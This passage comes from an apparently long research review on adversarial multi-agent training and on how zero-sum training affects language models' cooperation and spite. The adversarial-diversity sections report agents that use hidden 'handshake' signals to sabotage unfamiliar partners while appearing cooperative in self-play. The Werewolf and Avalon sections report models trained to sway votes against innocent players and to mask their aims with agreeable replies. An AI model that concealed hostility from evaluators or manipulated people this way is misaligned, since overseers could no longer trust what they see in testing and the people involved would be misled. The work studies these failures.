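and the learner receives the negative of this. Ideally, regret is the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's actual score, with the antagonist's score serving as an estimate of the best achievable. An impossible maze gives a regret of 0 − 0 = 0, so the adversary gains nothing by building one.

Suppose the adversary can choose among three mazes.

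| Maze | Best achievable score | Learner's score | Adversary's reward for failure | Adversary's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Hard | 8 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary picks the impossible maze if it is rewarded for the learner's failure, and the hard maze if it is rewarded for the learner's regret. Once the learner scores 8 on the hard maze, its regret there is 0, so the adversary rewarded for regret switches to the easy maze, where the learner can still gain a point.

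PAIRED is itself a zero-sum game between the learner and a team of the adversary and antagonist. Dennis and colleagues used the minimax theorem to prove that the learner's policy minimizes its worst-case regret if the game reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response. A zero-sum reward therefore does not have to produce impossible tasks, which come from rewarding the wrong quantity.

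The learners then attempted mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, learners trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for those whose adversary was rewarded when they failed. In a harder maze, the figures were 18 and 0 per cent. Learners that had practised on random mazes never solved either maze.

In another experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, at first with limited strength. When the experimenters removed the limit, the adversary rewarded for failure drove the robot's score to zero and kept it there, while the PAIRED adversary left the task solvable.

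These learners were alone in their mazes, so their results measure only skill. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method that uses regret to choose opponents as well as environments, but only for two-player zero-sum games such as laser tag. Choosing teammates this way is harder, because a teammate can behave differently depending on its partner.

### Partners trained to be incompatible

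Fictitious Co-Play relies on random starting points to produce partners with different conventions. Other methods try to create such partners deliberately. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, introduced one called LIPO. It trains each agent A to maximize

J(A, A) − w·J(A, B),

where J is the shared score, B is whichever other agent in the population scores best with A, and w is a positive weight. If A does well with copies of itself and badly with B, the two agents have presumably found different ways to play. Methods of this kind go by the name of adversarial diversity.

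An agent can also do well on this objective by ruining every game it plays with an outsider. Suppose w is 0.25.

| What the agent learns | Score with copies | Score with outsiders | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual convention | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| A different convention | 23 | 4 | 22 |
| The usual convention, plus sabotage of outsiders | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Sabotage has the highest value, even though the agent has learned no new way to cooperate. To sabotage outsiders, the agent has to distinguish them from copies of itself. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example from Overcooked in which a chef puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A copy would pick it up, so if the partner ignores the plate, the chef treats the partner as an outsider and spoils the game. Researchers call such a signal a handshake. It takes only a moment, so it barely affects the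 agent's score in games with copies.

In a common-payoff game, an agent tries to lower the shared score only if its social weight λ is below −1. These agents act as if λ were below −1 when paired with outsiders, but they cooperate fully with copies of themselves, so an experimenter who tested them only in self-play would see only the cooperation.

In a poster about LIPO, Charakorn and colleagues acknowledged that its agents have an incentive to act adversarially towards agents that behave differently, and might be unsuitable for playing with people. They intended the LIPO agents as practice partners for another agent, which might learn to adapt to whomever it meets. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, agents trained with LIPO partners were more robust.

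### Measuring the sabotage

A low cross-play score can result from either sabotage or clashing conventions. Researchers can measure sabotage more directly in Hanabi, because players can sometimes be certain from hints that a card is unplayable. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) counted how often agents played such cards anyway.

They trained each agent to be incompatible with one of four existing agents, its target. In the plain method, a quarter of training games were played with the target, with the reward reversed. They compared this with their own method, ADVERSITY. The table shows the average number of sabotaging moves per game.

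| Partner | Plain method | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Target that prefers number hints | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Target that prefers colour hints | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Target that imitates people | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| Target trained by off-belief learning | 2.04 | 0.09 |
| The three agents that were not its target | 1.57 | 0.05 |

In this version of Hanabi, a team that plays three wrong cards scores zero. Agents trained by the plain method scored nearly 24 with copies of themselves. With their targets, they scored almost zero and caused an average of 2.67 of the three errors themselves. The count for the second target is lower partly because a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. With that target, the agents often played cards they knew nothing about, which is also a bad move but does not count as sabotage.

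The last row is the most relevant to dispositions. The agents had practised sabotaging only one target, but they also sabotaged games with agents they had never played with. They seem to have learned to sabotage any partner that did not play like a copy of themselves. Inexperience with these partners is a less likely explanation, because the agents played cards that the hints had already ruled out.

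ADVERSITY makes it hard for an agent to tell whom it is playing with. At each step, training randomly treats the partner either as a copy of the agent, with the normal reward, or as the target, with the reward reversed. It also reinterprets the earlier moves to fit that choice. The agent has to find moves that a copy would understand and the target would misread. ADVERSITY agents still scored only 2 to 9 points with their targets, but they caused about half of the errors, as one would expect from an honest misunderstanding.

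This reinterpretation depends on hidden cards, so it does not work in Overcooked, where both players see everything. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes a method called CoMeDi for such games. In some training games, the agent starts with a mixture of moves from games with copies and games with outsiders, then switches at a random moment to ordinary self-play with the normal reward. The agent can then no longer conclude from a failed handshake that the reward is reversed, and sabotage may lower its score.

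One test of CoMeDi used a game in which two players move along a line of five positions and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Agents trained without the mixed games stepped off in 16 per cent of games with outsiders, while those trained with them never did. However, when the mixed games had too much weight, the second agent played exactly like the first in 24 per cent of their games together, which defeated the purpose of the method.

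In a study with 25 people in Overcooked's Coordination Ring, an agent trained with CoMeDi's partners averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for one trained with partners from the version without mixed games and 2.08 for a self-play agent. The people played with these agents, not with the saboteurs themselves. The partner-trained agents had learned partly by imitating their partners, but only from games that each partner played with its own copy, which contained no sabotage.

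CoMeDi's mixed games require extra training. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) replaces them with simulated self-play starting from positions reached with other agents. This gives an agent a reason to cooperate even from positions it would never reach with a copy of itself.

### Why regret is not enough for partners

PAIRED's solution to impossible mazes does not fully solve the problem of partners that sabotage play. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines a learner's regret with a partner as the best possible teammate's score with that partner minus the learner's score. A partner rewarded for this regret benefits if some teammate can play well with it, but benefits even more if the learner does terribly.

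One remedy is to give the partner a bonus for its score with its best teammate. Let R_max be the highest score any team can reach and R_min the lowest score any partner can produce with the learner. Wang and colleagues proved that with a bonus weight b, the partner and its best teammate must score at least

(b·R_max + R_min)/(b + 1).

If R_max is 100, R_min is 0 and b is 4, the guarantee is 80. But the guarantee covers only games that the partner plays with its best teammate from the start. The partner can still cooperate in positions that arise with this teammate and become useless in all other positions, which has the same effect as a handshake. This cannot happen with a maze, because its walls are the same for every agent.

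Wang and colleagues therefore apply the regret and the bonus from every position that comes up in training, including those the learner reaches. A partner that becomes useless partway through a game loses reward, because even its best teammate could not score from there. In Overcooked and a foraging game, learners trained this way did substantially better with unfamiliar teammates than learners trained by the comparison methods.

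### Rational Policy Gradient

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) rules out sabotage in a different way. It lets an adversary harm its partner only by playing a policy that would be the best response to some possible partner. It illustrates the rule with a common-payoff game in which X chooses a row and Y chooses a column.

| | Y chooses C | Y chooses D | Y chooses E |
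|---|---|---|---|
| **X chooses A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **X chooses B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The pairs (A, C) and (B, E) are two different conventions. Each scores 1, and a pair with one player from each convention scores 0. If the first pair switches to (A, D), its score falls to 0.9, and B with D scores −1. Suppose the training objective subtracts w times the total score of the two mixed pairs. Then (A, D) contributes 0.9 + w to the objective and (A, C) contributes 1, so training rewards D over C whenever w is above 0.1.

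D is worse than C whatever X does, so it is never a best response, and the rule excludes it. Hiding the partner's identity would not help here, because the players move only once and cannot exchange a handshake. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this is why earlier remedies can fail.

To apply the rule to neural networks, the researchers give each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximize its own score with the manipulator. The manipulator is rewarded for the harmful objective and plays so that the adversary learns a harmful policy. It does this by calculating how its own behaviour will change the adversary's next learning step. After training, they discard the manipulators.

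They compared three methods in Overcooked's Cramped Room.

| Method | Score with copies | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

In videos, agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an outsider could not serve soup. This sabotage caused their low cross-play scores, and the third method's perfect score suggests that few conventions in this kitchen are truly incompatible.

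In another game, players earned points for matching the colours of their coins. The researchers added a square that took 0.1 points from both players for each step that either stood on it. CoMeDi agents learned to seek out this square when playing with outsiders, while agents trained with the new method avoided it. CoMeDi had eliminated the most obvious sabotage in the line game from its own paper, so its success seems to depend on the game, and perhaps on how much weight the mixed games are given.

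Partners can also fail together without sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues used their method to search for a partner that would expose weaknesses in an agent trained by self-play in Cramped Room. The agent scored 240 with itself but only 4.6 with the partner they found. Its strategy relied on both chefs circling clockwise. The partner circled anticlockwise, which is also a sensible way to move, and the two chefs blocked each other. The scores alone don't distinguish this failure from the blocked plate dispenser. The result also suggests that the perfect cross-play score in the table came partly from agents learning to adapt, not only from a lack of possible conventions.

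The same approach can make agents more robust. In a version of the coin game where players couldn't see each other's positions, a self-play agent scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against an adversary that maximized the agent's regret. An agent trained with the new version of PAIRED scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 against the same type of adversary. The extra manipulators made adversarial diversity about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that training always ends in a rational policy.

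The rule makes no difference in two-player zero-sum games, where minimizing the opponent's score is already a best response. It allows aggression in Chicken, since driving straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, and it allows harm to others that doesn't lower the agent's own score. The rule therefore prevents an agent from giving up its own points for no possible benefit, but it doesn't make the agent give any weight to other players' points.

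### What the saboteurs may have learned

The saboteurs show that an agent can learn to treat copies and strangers in opposite ways, and that hostility learned with one partner can extend to others. But they learned to harm outsiders because the training objective directly rewarded it, so they are not evidence that winning zero-sum games makes agents spiteful. A zero-sum game, by contrast, rewards an agent for its own gains and never requires it to give any up.

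The tests with unfamiliar Hanabi partners came closest to showing whether the hostility carries over, but they used the same game and the same ways of sabotaging it. None of these studies moved saboteurs to a different game, or later rewarded them for cooperating with strangers to see how long the sabotage lasted.

The saboteurs' aim is also unclear. In a common-payoff game, an agent that tries to hurt its partner behaves the same as one that tries to lower the team's score or its own. Researchers could distinguish these aims by giving the two chefs in Overcooked separate pots and scores. An agent that had learned to hurt strangers would leave its own pot to block the other chef's, while one that had only learned to keep its own score low would stop cooking and leave the other chef alone.

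## Language models trained on zero-sum games

The agents that learned to sabotage games of Hanabi and Overcooked could play only the game they had trained on. A language model can read the rules of a new game, so researchers can train it on a zero-sum game and then test it with a partner in another. Several groups have trained language models on zero-sum games, mostly to improve their reasoning. The few cooperative tests suggest that this training can make a model better at working with a copy of itself. They provide much less evidence about whether the model would help a player whose payoff differs from its own.

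### Self-play as practice in reasoning

SPIRAL, a method by Liu and colleagues, has one language model play both sides of three text games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (two players bet with a three-card deck) and Simple Negotiation (players trade resources). The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0, so even a trade that gives both negotiators goods they value more can't raise both rewards.

The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and training makes the text that led to good results more likely. One role often has an advantage, such as moving first in Tic-Tac-Toe, so SPIRAL keeps a running average result b for each role in each game. It then calculates

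A = R − b,

where R is the player's result. The number A, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages what the player wrote. Suppose the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A draw then has an advantage of −0.4 for the first player and 0.4 for the second. Without separate averages, the baseline would be 0, because the two players' results cancel out, and the model would learn nothing from a draw.

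Liu and colleagues call this role-conditioned advantage estimation. Without it, the models began to leave their reasoning blank after about 200 training steps. The method makes learning steadier, but it doesn't change which policies earn the most reward, so it doesn't push the social weight λ up or down.

SPIRAL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight reasoning benchmarks. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4, while imitating 25,000 game transcripts from a larger model raised it to only 39.7. Liu and colleagues found examples of the same habits, including working through cases and calculating expected values, in game transcripts and in solutions to maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, gained only 2 points.

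Each model answers the benchmark questions alone, so these gains are evidence that skill carries over, but not that cooperation does. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on seven unfamiliar games, mainly to see how well the models' playing skill generalized.

### More games, but few partners

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of games by having a language model write new ones. Fixed code assigns the rewards, which guarantees that every game is zero-sum. A second model programs each game separately from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions produce different results. This added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, with 336 variants in all.

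Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base first to imitate a larger model's games against itself, and then through self-play. Its average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and to 64.9 after self-play, so most of the improvement came before the model received any reward for winning. When they removed the reasoning from the transcripts and left only the moves, the score fell to 28.8, so the model seems to have benefited mostly from the worked reasoning.

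The 13 benchmarks cover mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of changing situations, and none involves a partner. All 336 variants of the training games are zero-sum, so training on them couldn't have corrected a spiteful model.

In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a broader mixture of maths problems, Tic-Tac-Toe, a word game with a hidden impostor, and simple games defined by payoff tables. The payoff-table games included the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so the training was not purely zero-sum. In these games, the model earned a reward if its action fitted a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means accusing the other prisoner. In the stag hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare both fit an equilibrium, so the rule doesn't specifically favour cooperation.

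*GIFT* reports a "Social" score from SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations. Training on Tic-Tac-Toe alone raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 27.6 to 64.1 per cent, and training on maths alone raised it to 65.9 per cent. SocialIQA questions have three options, so the original score was below chance, and the model may have had trouble giving answers in the right form. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Tic-Tac-Toe training raised the score only from 75.4 to 76.4 per cent. A higher score also wouldn't show that a model behaves more considerately, because a model can know what a considerate person would do and still not do it.

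### Hanabi after Tic-Tac-Toe and poker

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It trained copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on different combinations of Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi. Mini Hanabi has eight cards in two colours, and both players gain a point for each card either of them plays correctly, up to 4 points.

They tested each model with a copy of itself on Mini Hanabi and on Simple Hanabi, a larger version that none of the models had trained on. They also tested the models in AutoGen, a system where several agents work together on maths and science questions. The Hanabi scores below are percentages of the maximum, and the AutoGen scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

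| Training | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00 | 13.88 | 79.14 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 50.48 | 29.75 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker | 44.98 | 29.35 | 81.54 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker | 24.48 | 11.48 | 80.34 |
| SPIRAL | 37.35 | 13.93 | 80.05 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.55 | 33.93 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 54.33 | 36.75 | 82.15 |

Training on each competitive game alone made the model better at Hanabi. Tic-Tac-Toe produced about 80 per cent of the improvement that came from training on Mini Hanabi itself. Yuan and colleagues report seven versions of Tic-Tac-Toe training, with different learning rules, penalties or opponents. All seven resulting models beat the untrained model on Mini Hanabi, scoring between 34.80 and 50.48.

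Some of what carried over was probably basic, such as keeping responses short enough. A player whose response is too long loses the game, and the main Tic-Tac-Toe model lost 9.6 per cent of its Mini Hanabi games this way. A version trained without a penalty for long responses lost 20.4 per cent this way and scored only 38.18. Training also deducted 10 points for an invalid action, far more than for losing a game of Tic-Tac-Toe. Both copies of the model could avoid these penalties at once, so even the training on competitive games was not strictly zero-sum.

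The exception is the model trained on both competitive games, which scored lower on Mini Hanabi than the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of cooperative training, but that doesn't explain why training on either Tic-Tac-Toe or Kuhn Poker alone helped. Spite is not a good explanation either, since Hanabi partners share a score.

Unstable training is a more plausible explanation. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on all three games using SPIRAL's role-conditioned advantages, and it scored only 24.93 on Mini Hanabi, even though it had practised that game. They could test this explanation by repeating the two-game training with several random seeds and counting the games lost to overlong responses.

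### A smaller gain described as a drop

In AutoGen, where models work together, the untrained model scored 79.14, the model trained on both competitive games scored 80.34, and the model trained on all three games scored 82.15. Yuan and colleagues write that the model trained on both competitive games "suffers a significant performance drop", but they are comparing it with the model trained on all three games, and it scored 1.20 points higher than the untrained model.

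The gap between the two trained models also depends heavily on a difference of only two questions. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the mixed model got 20 right and the competitive model 18, which accounts for more than half of the difference in their overall averages.

Other results make it doubtful that cooperative practice was the cause. The model trained only on Kuhn Poker and the one trained only on Hanabi both scored 81.54. The model trained on all three games with SPIRAL's advantages scored 80.39, almost the same as the competitive model.

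Yuan and colleagues give some evidence that models learned to take their partners into account. In Hanabi, a trained model considered whether a hint meant it should play a particular card. In AutoGen, the same model inferred that its collaborator might be unsure of its answer because the collaborator had not ended the conversation. In a separate test, where models debated science questions, the share of coordination failures between agents was 11.5 percentage points lower for the mixed model than for the untrained one. The mixed model strayed from the task less and ignored the other agents less often. However, it had trained on both kinds of game, so this analysis can't show which kind was responsible.

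Another of their models shows that a loss of ability could easily be mistaken for hostility. After they trained it on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert instead of a copy of itself, it scored zero on Mini Hanabi. But it also lost every game of Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, which a competitive agent would want to win. It still answered 86 per cent of the questions on a maths benchmark. An invalid move loses the game immediately, so the model may have failed simply because it couldn't produce valid moves in unfamiliar games.

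### Learning to divide books, hats and balls

All the Hanabi scores come from models playing with copies of themselves, so we can't tell from them whether the models relied on private conventions. An earlier experiment by Liao and colleagues did include human partners. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, on the three versions of Deal or No Deal, in which each player's reward is X + λY.

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games.
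2. The program calculates the average reward and keeps the transcripts of players who did better than average.
3. It trains the model to imitate these transcripts, then starts again with the new model, for up to ten rounds.

The table shows the average scores before training and the best average scores afterwards. The cooperative reward includes both players' item points, so its maximum is 19 instead of 10.

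| Version | Partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | Copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | Person | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive (λ = 0) | Copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Semi-competitive (λ = 0) | Person | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Self-play clearly helped these models play with unfamiliar human partners, which it did not do for many of the agents in Overcooked and Hanabi. GPT-3.5 had learned from text written by many people, which may have kept it from developing conventions that only its self-play partners would understand. Ten rounds may also have been too few for such conventions to form.

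Most of the gain came from reaching deals more often. In the semi-competitive version, the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent. In games that ended in a deal, the models' scores hardly changed with training. The models had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but apparently not to bargain better.

They also became more truthful, or at least more consistent. GPT-4 checked their messages for lies about an item's value, impossible divisions and contradictions of what the players had agreed. The share of messages it flagged fell from 27 to 6 per cent in the semi-competitive version, where each model was rewarded only for its own points, and from 24 to 4 per cent in the cooperative one.

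### A convention from strict competition

In the strictly competitive version (λ = −1), the models got better at reaching deals with copies of themselves, but in preliminary tests they failed to reach a deal with people in roughly 95 per cent of games. They also didn't improve against GPT-4, which the model from each round played 100 times.

Liao and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the model had learned to submit the other side's share instead of its own. Suppose the players are dividing three books, two hats and a ball, and they agree that the model will take one book and both hats and its partner will take the rest. Each player should then submit its own share, but the model would submit two books and the ball.

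If two copies of the model each submit the other's share, their proposals add up to the full set, so the deal is valid, although each copy receives what the other was meant to get. If the partner is a person who follows the instructions, both players ask for two books and the ball. These proposals don't add up to the full set, so both players score nothing.

This is a private convention, not an attempt by the model to hold out for a better deal or punish anyone. Conventions usually develop between teammates, but even strict competitors had to submit matching proposals to complete a deal, so the copies had something to coordinate on.

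The zero-sum reward did play an indirect part. Few games ended in a deal with a positive score for either player, so the researchers also kept games in which a deal gave both players zero. Liao and colleagues suggest that a strange habit that happened to work could spread because the model had so few successful games to imitate. A more skilled starting model or a larger number of useful games might have prevented this.

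Even without this mistake, the low rate of agreement would not have been evidence of hostility. In the strictly competitive version, any deal that puts one player ahead puts the other behind, and the player who is behind would do better by refusing it and scoring zero. Two perfect players might therefore hardly ever agree. A better test for spite would correct the inverted proposals and have the model play the semi-competitive version.

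### Reading and steering other players

Social deduction games require more understanding of other people than Tic-Tac-Toe does. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the wolves' team, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. One team wins and the other loses, so the game is zero-sum between teams, but players have to work with teammates whose identities they may not know.

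Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first trained models with a reward of 1 if their side won and 0 if it lost. The other players were fixed language models. The trained models did not reliably improve. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 at one point but ended at about 0.38. In Secret Hitler, where elections and policies give clearer clues about who is on which team, it ended at about 0.63. A win depends on so many messages and votes that it is hard to tell from the final result which of them helped.

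Rewards for specific social skills worked better. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to identify each player's team in Avalon, another hidden-role game, and its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. Models also got better at using new evidence during a game.

To measure influence in Avalon, the researchers had other players vote on a proposed team twice, before and after reading the trained model's message. They rewarded the model mainly for achieving the result it was assigned, and all five models improved at this. They also trained a model to play the wolves' helper in a shorter version of Werewolf, where it had to turn votes against an innocent player. The effect varied greatly between models.

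Harming the innocent player helped the model's own side win, so it was not spite by itself. A spiteful agent could use this skill, but a friendly one could also use it to defend someone from a false accusation.

The Assassin role in Avalon also shows why agreeable behaviour is poor evidence of goodwill. The Assassin is on the evil side, which can still win after failing its missions if the Assassin correctly guesses which player is Merlin. A model trained in this role learned to give short, agreeable replies for most of the game and concentrate on the final guess. Anyone who counted how often it agreed with others might have called it cooperative.

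A well-meaning model can also hurt its own side through poor judgment, for example by persuading its teammates in Werewolf to vote out the wrong person. In an experiment without any training, Zhang and colleagues prompted the good side to plan how to influence others, to keep track of who might be a wolf, or to do both. Qwen3-4B's side won 21 per cent of games with neither instruction, 12 per cent when told only to plan its influence, and 34 per cent with both instructions.

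Finally, the researchers trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for reading others correctly and moving votes in a useful direction. The side's win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and human evaluators rated the learned behaviour as more persuasive and socially useful. But a single policy controlled the whole side, so some of the improvement may have depended on private conventions between its players. These measures all come from inside the games, so they don't show how the models would treat someone in an ordinary negotiation.

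### Ability and willingness

Zero-sum training might make a model better at working out what would help another player but less willing to help when doing so would lower its own payoff. Such a model could still score higher in ordinary Hanabi, where all players share one score and helping requires no such sacrifice.

The prompts in *MARSHAL* may have hidden a change in the model's willingness to cooperate. The prompt for the competitive games tells the model to make the best decisions "to win", while the prompt for Hanabi describes a cooperative game and asks for the highest score. A model could learn to treat others as enemies whenever it is told to win and still cooperate when told that the game is cooperative. The training also penalized large departures from the original model, which would tend to preserve its existing dispositions.

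Researchers could test willingness to help by changing who gets the points in Hanabi. Suppose each player scores only for the cards it plays itself, and a hint takes 0.2 points from the player who gives it but earns the player who receives it 1 point on average. In the final round, when nobody can return the favour, a selfish player should not give the hint. A player that maximizes X + λY, where X is its own score and Y is the other player's, should give it only if λ is above 0.2.

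Keeping quiet would still not be evidence of spite, so the experimenter could also let a player give up 0.2 points to destroy a card worth 1 point to its partner, again when the partner can't respond. Only a player with λ below −0.2 should do so. The experimenter would first have to check that each model understood the new scoring, for instance by asking it how every option would change both scores. The experimenter could then compare the original model with copies trained for equally long on Tic-Tac-Toe, on Kuhn Poker and on ordinary Hanabi. If the copies trained on competitive games understood the options as well as the other models but destroyed more cards, greater skill could not explain the difference.

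## Language models fine-tuned on payoffs and tested on other games

In Hanabi a player can't gain by hurting its partner, so a high score there doesn't show that a model gives any weight to its partner's interests. Other researchers have fine-tuned language models on one game and then tested some of them in situations where the players' payoffs differ. Selfish behaviour can carry over from the training game to these tests. But most of the training games were general-sum, and few of the tests let a model give up some of its own payoff to harm someone else.

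### Selfishness after the prisoner's dilemma

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), used reinforcement learning to train a language model to maximize its payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds. The model learned to defect against (betray) its cooperative opponent. They then gave the model three tests from psychology and economics and compared its answers with those it gave before training.

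- In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum between itself and another player, who has no say.
- Social Value Orientation (SVO) is a series of choices between ways of dividing points, which measures how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff.
- The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements about themselves. The admiration statements are about being special, and the rivalry statements are about looking down on others and wanting rivals to fail.

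The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original. The abstract does not give the size of the change or report a separate increase in rivalry, so the result is evidence that the social weight λ fell towards zero, but not that it became negative.

The Dictator Game could not have shown a fall below zero. A player who keeps X of 10 points leaves the other 10 − X. The game is therefore constant-sum, so a selfish player and a spiteful one both keep everything.

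SVO can detect spite because some of its choices change the two players' total payoff. Its result is an angle. Suppose the possible divisions lie on a circle, with one's own payoff X on the horizontal axis and the other person's payoff Y on the vertical axis. An agent that maximizes X + λY picks the point in the direction (1, λ) from the centre, so λ is the tangent of the angle. The table's cut-offs come from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025).

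| Category | SVO angle | Corresponding λ |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Above 57.15° | Above 1.55 |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 0.41 to 1.55 |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −0.21 to 0.41 |
| Competitive | Below −12.04° | Below −0.21 |

The individualistic category includes mild kindness and mild spite. A model that moves from 30° to 5° has become more selfish (λ falls from 0.58 to 0.09) but would still give up a little to help someone. A model at −6° would also count as individualistic, although its λ of about −0.1 makes it mildly spiteful. Researchers therefore need the angle as well as the category to find out whether training makes a model spiteful.

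The questionnaire predicts behaviour in people. According to *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), prosocial people cooperate more in the Centipede Game, where players repeatedly choose between an immediate gain and letting a shared pot grow. The questionnaire is weaker evidence for a language model, because a model can agree with a statement about wanting rivals to fail without ever acting that way.

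The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game, and training on it penalizes different values of λ than zero-sum training does. With the prison sentences used earlier, an agent betrays a cooperative partner whenever its λ is below 0.25, so rewarding the agent's own payoff penalizes any kindness above that level. Zero-sum rewards penalize only weights of 1 or more, so an agent with λ = 0.5 could play chess perfectly but would lose reward in the prisoner's dilemma. Jiao and colleagues' result shows that training on a narrow game can change how a model treats others elsewhere, but not that a zero-sum game would have the same effect.

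### Training towards chosen preferences

Fine-tuning can also make a model less selfish. In other experiments on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, researchers rewarded language models for moral behaviour. One reward was deontological, based on the action itself, and another was utilitarian, based on the consequences for both players. Moral rewards led a model to unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games.

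Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o with demonstrations instead of rewards. They calculated the best choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma for two imaginary players, one purely self-interested and one that also considered what would happen if everybody acted as it did. The demonstrations consisted of these choices and the reasoning behind them.

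They first estimated the original model's preferences with a formula that includes envy (α) and guilt (β). Leaving out a small moral term, it is

X − α·max(0, Y − X) − β·max(0, X − Y).

The player loses α for each point it is behind and β for each point it is ahead. This is equivalent to a λ of β/(1 − β) when the player is ahead and −α/(1 + α) when it is behind. The estimates for GPT-4o imply a λ of about 1.56 when ahead and −0.03 when behind. The estimates for people who played the same games imply 0.32 and −0.14.

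A single λ would therefore describe neither GPT-4o nor people very well. GPT-4o also started out so generous that training could make it much more selfish without making it spiteful. The estimates are only a rough summary because the model cooperated at about the same rate whatever the payoffs were.

The differences carried over to a pricing game between two firms. When the prompt emphasized competition, the self-interested model charged the equilibrium price, while the moral model charged well below it. Low prices help customers, though they could look like an attack on the rival to someone who considered only the firms' profits. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, both models charged more than the equilibrium price, and the original GPT-4o charged close to a monopoly price.

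### A transfer grid for fifteen games

In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between many more games. They took 49 language models with at most 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned 15 copies of each, one per game. They then tested every copy on all 15 games, which gave a 15-by-15 grid of results for each model.

Two of the games, rock-paper-scissors and Matching Pennies, are zero-sum. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The other games include the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Chicken and Harmony. In Harmony, each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

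The training worked as follows.

1. A program generated random payoffs that fitted the rules of a game.
2. It calculated a Nash equilibrium, choosing one with mixed strategies if there were several.
3. It drew an action at random with the equilibrium probabilities.
4. The model learned to predict that action from a description of the payoffs. The description did not name the game, and random letters stood for the actions.

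Each copy saw 20,000 examples. The models earned no payoffs and had no opponents, so they learned to imitate a solution, not to win.

To score a model, Caiata and colleagues compared the probability it gave each action with the equilibrium probability. The error is the average squared difference. The transfer score is

log((error before training + c) / (error after training + c)),

where c is about 0.003 and keeps very small errors from dominating. A positive score means that training on one game brought the model closer to equilibrium in another.

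A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the model cooperates more. Suppose a model cooperates 80 per cent of the time in every game, and training on rock-paper-scissors makes it choose each action half the time in any two-action game. In this stag hunt, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3.

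| Tested on | Cooperation at equilibrium | Error before | Error after | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Stag hunt | 66.7% | 0.018 | 0.028 | −0.39 |
| Harmony | 100% | 0.04 | 0.25 | −1.77 |

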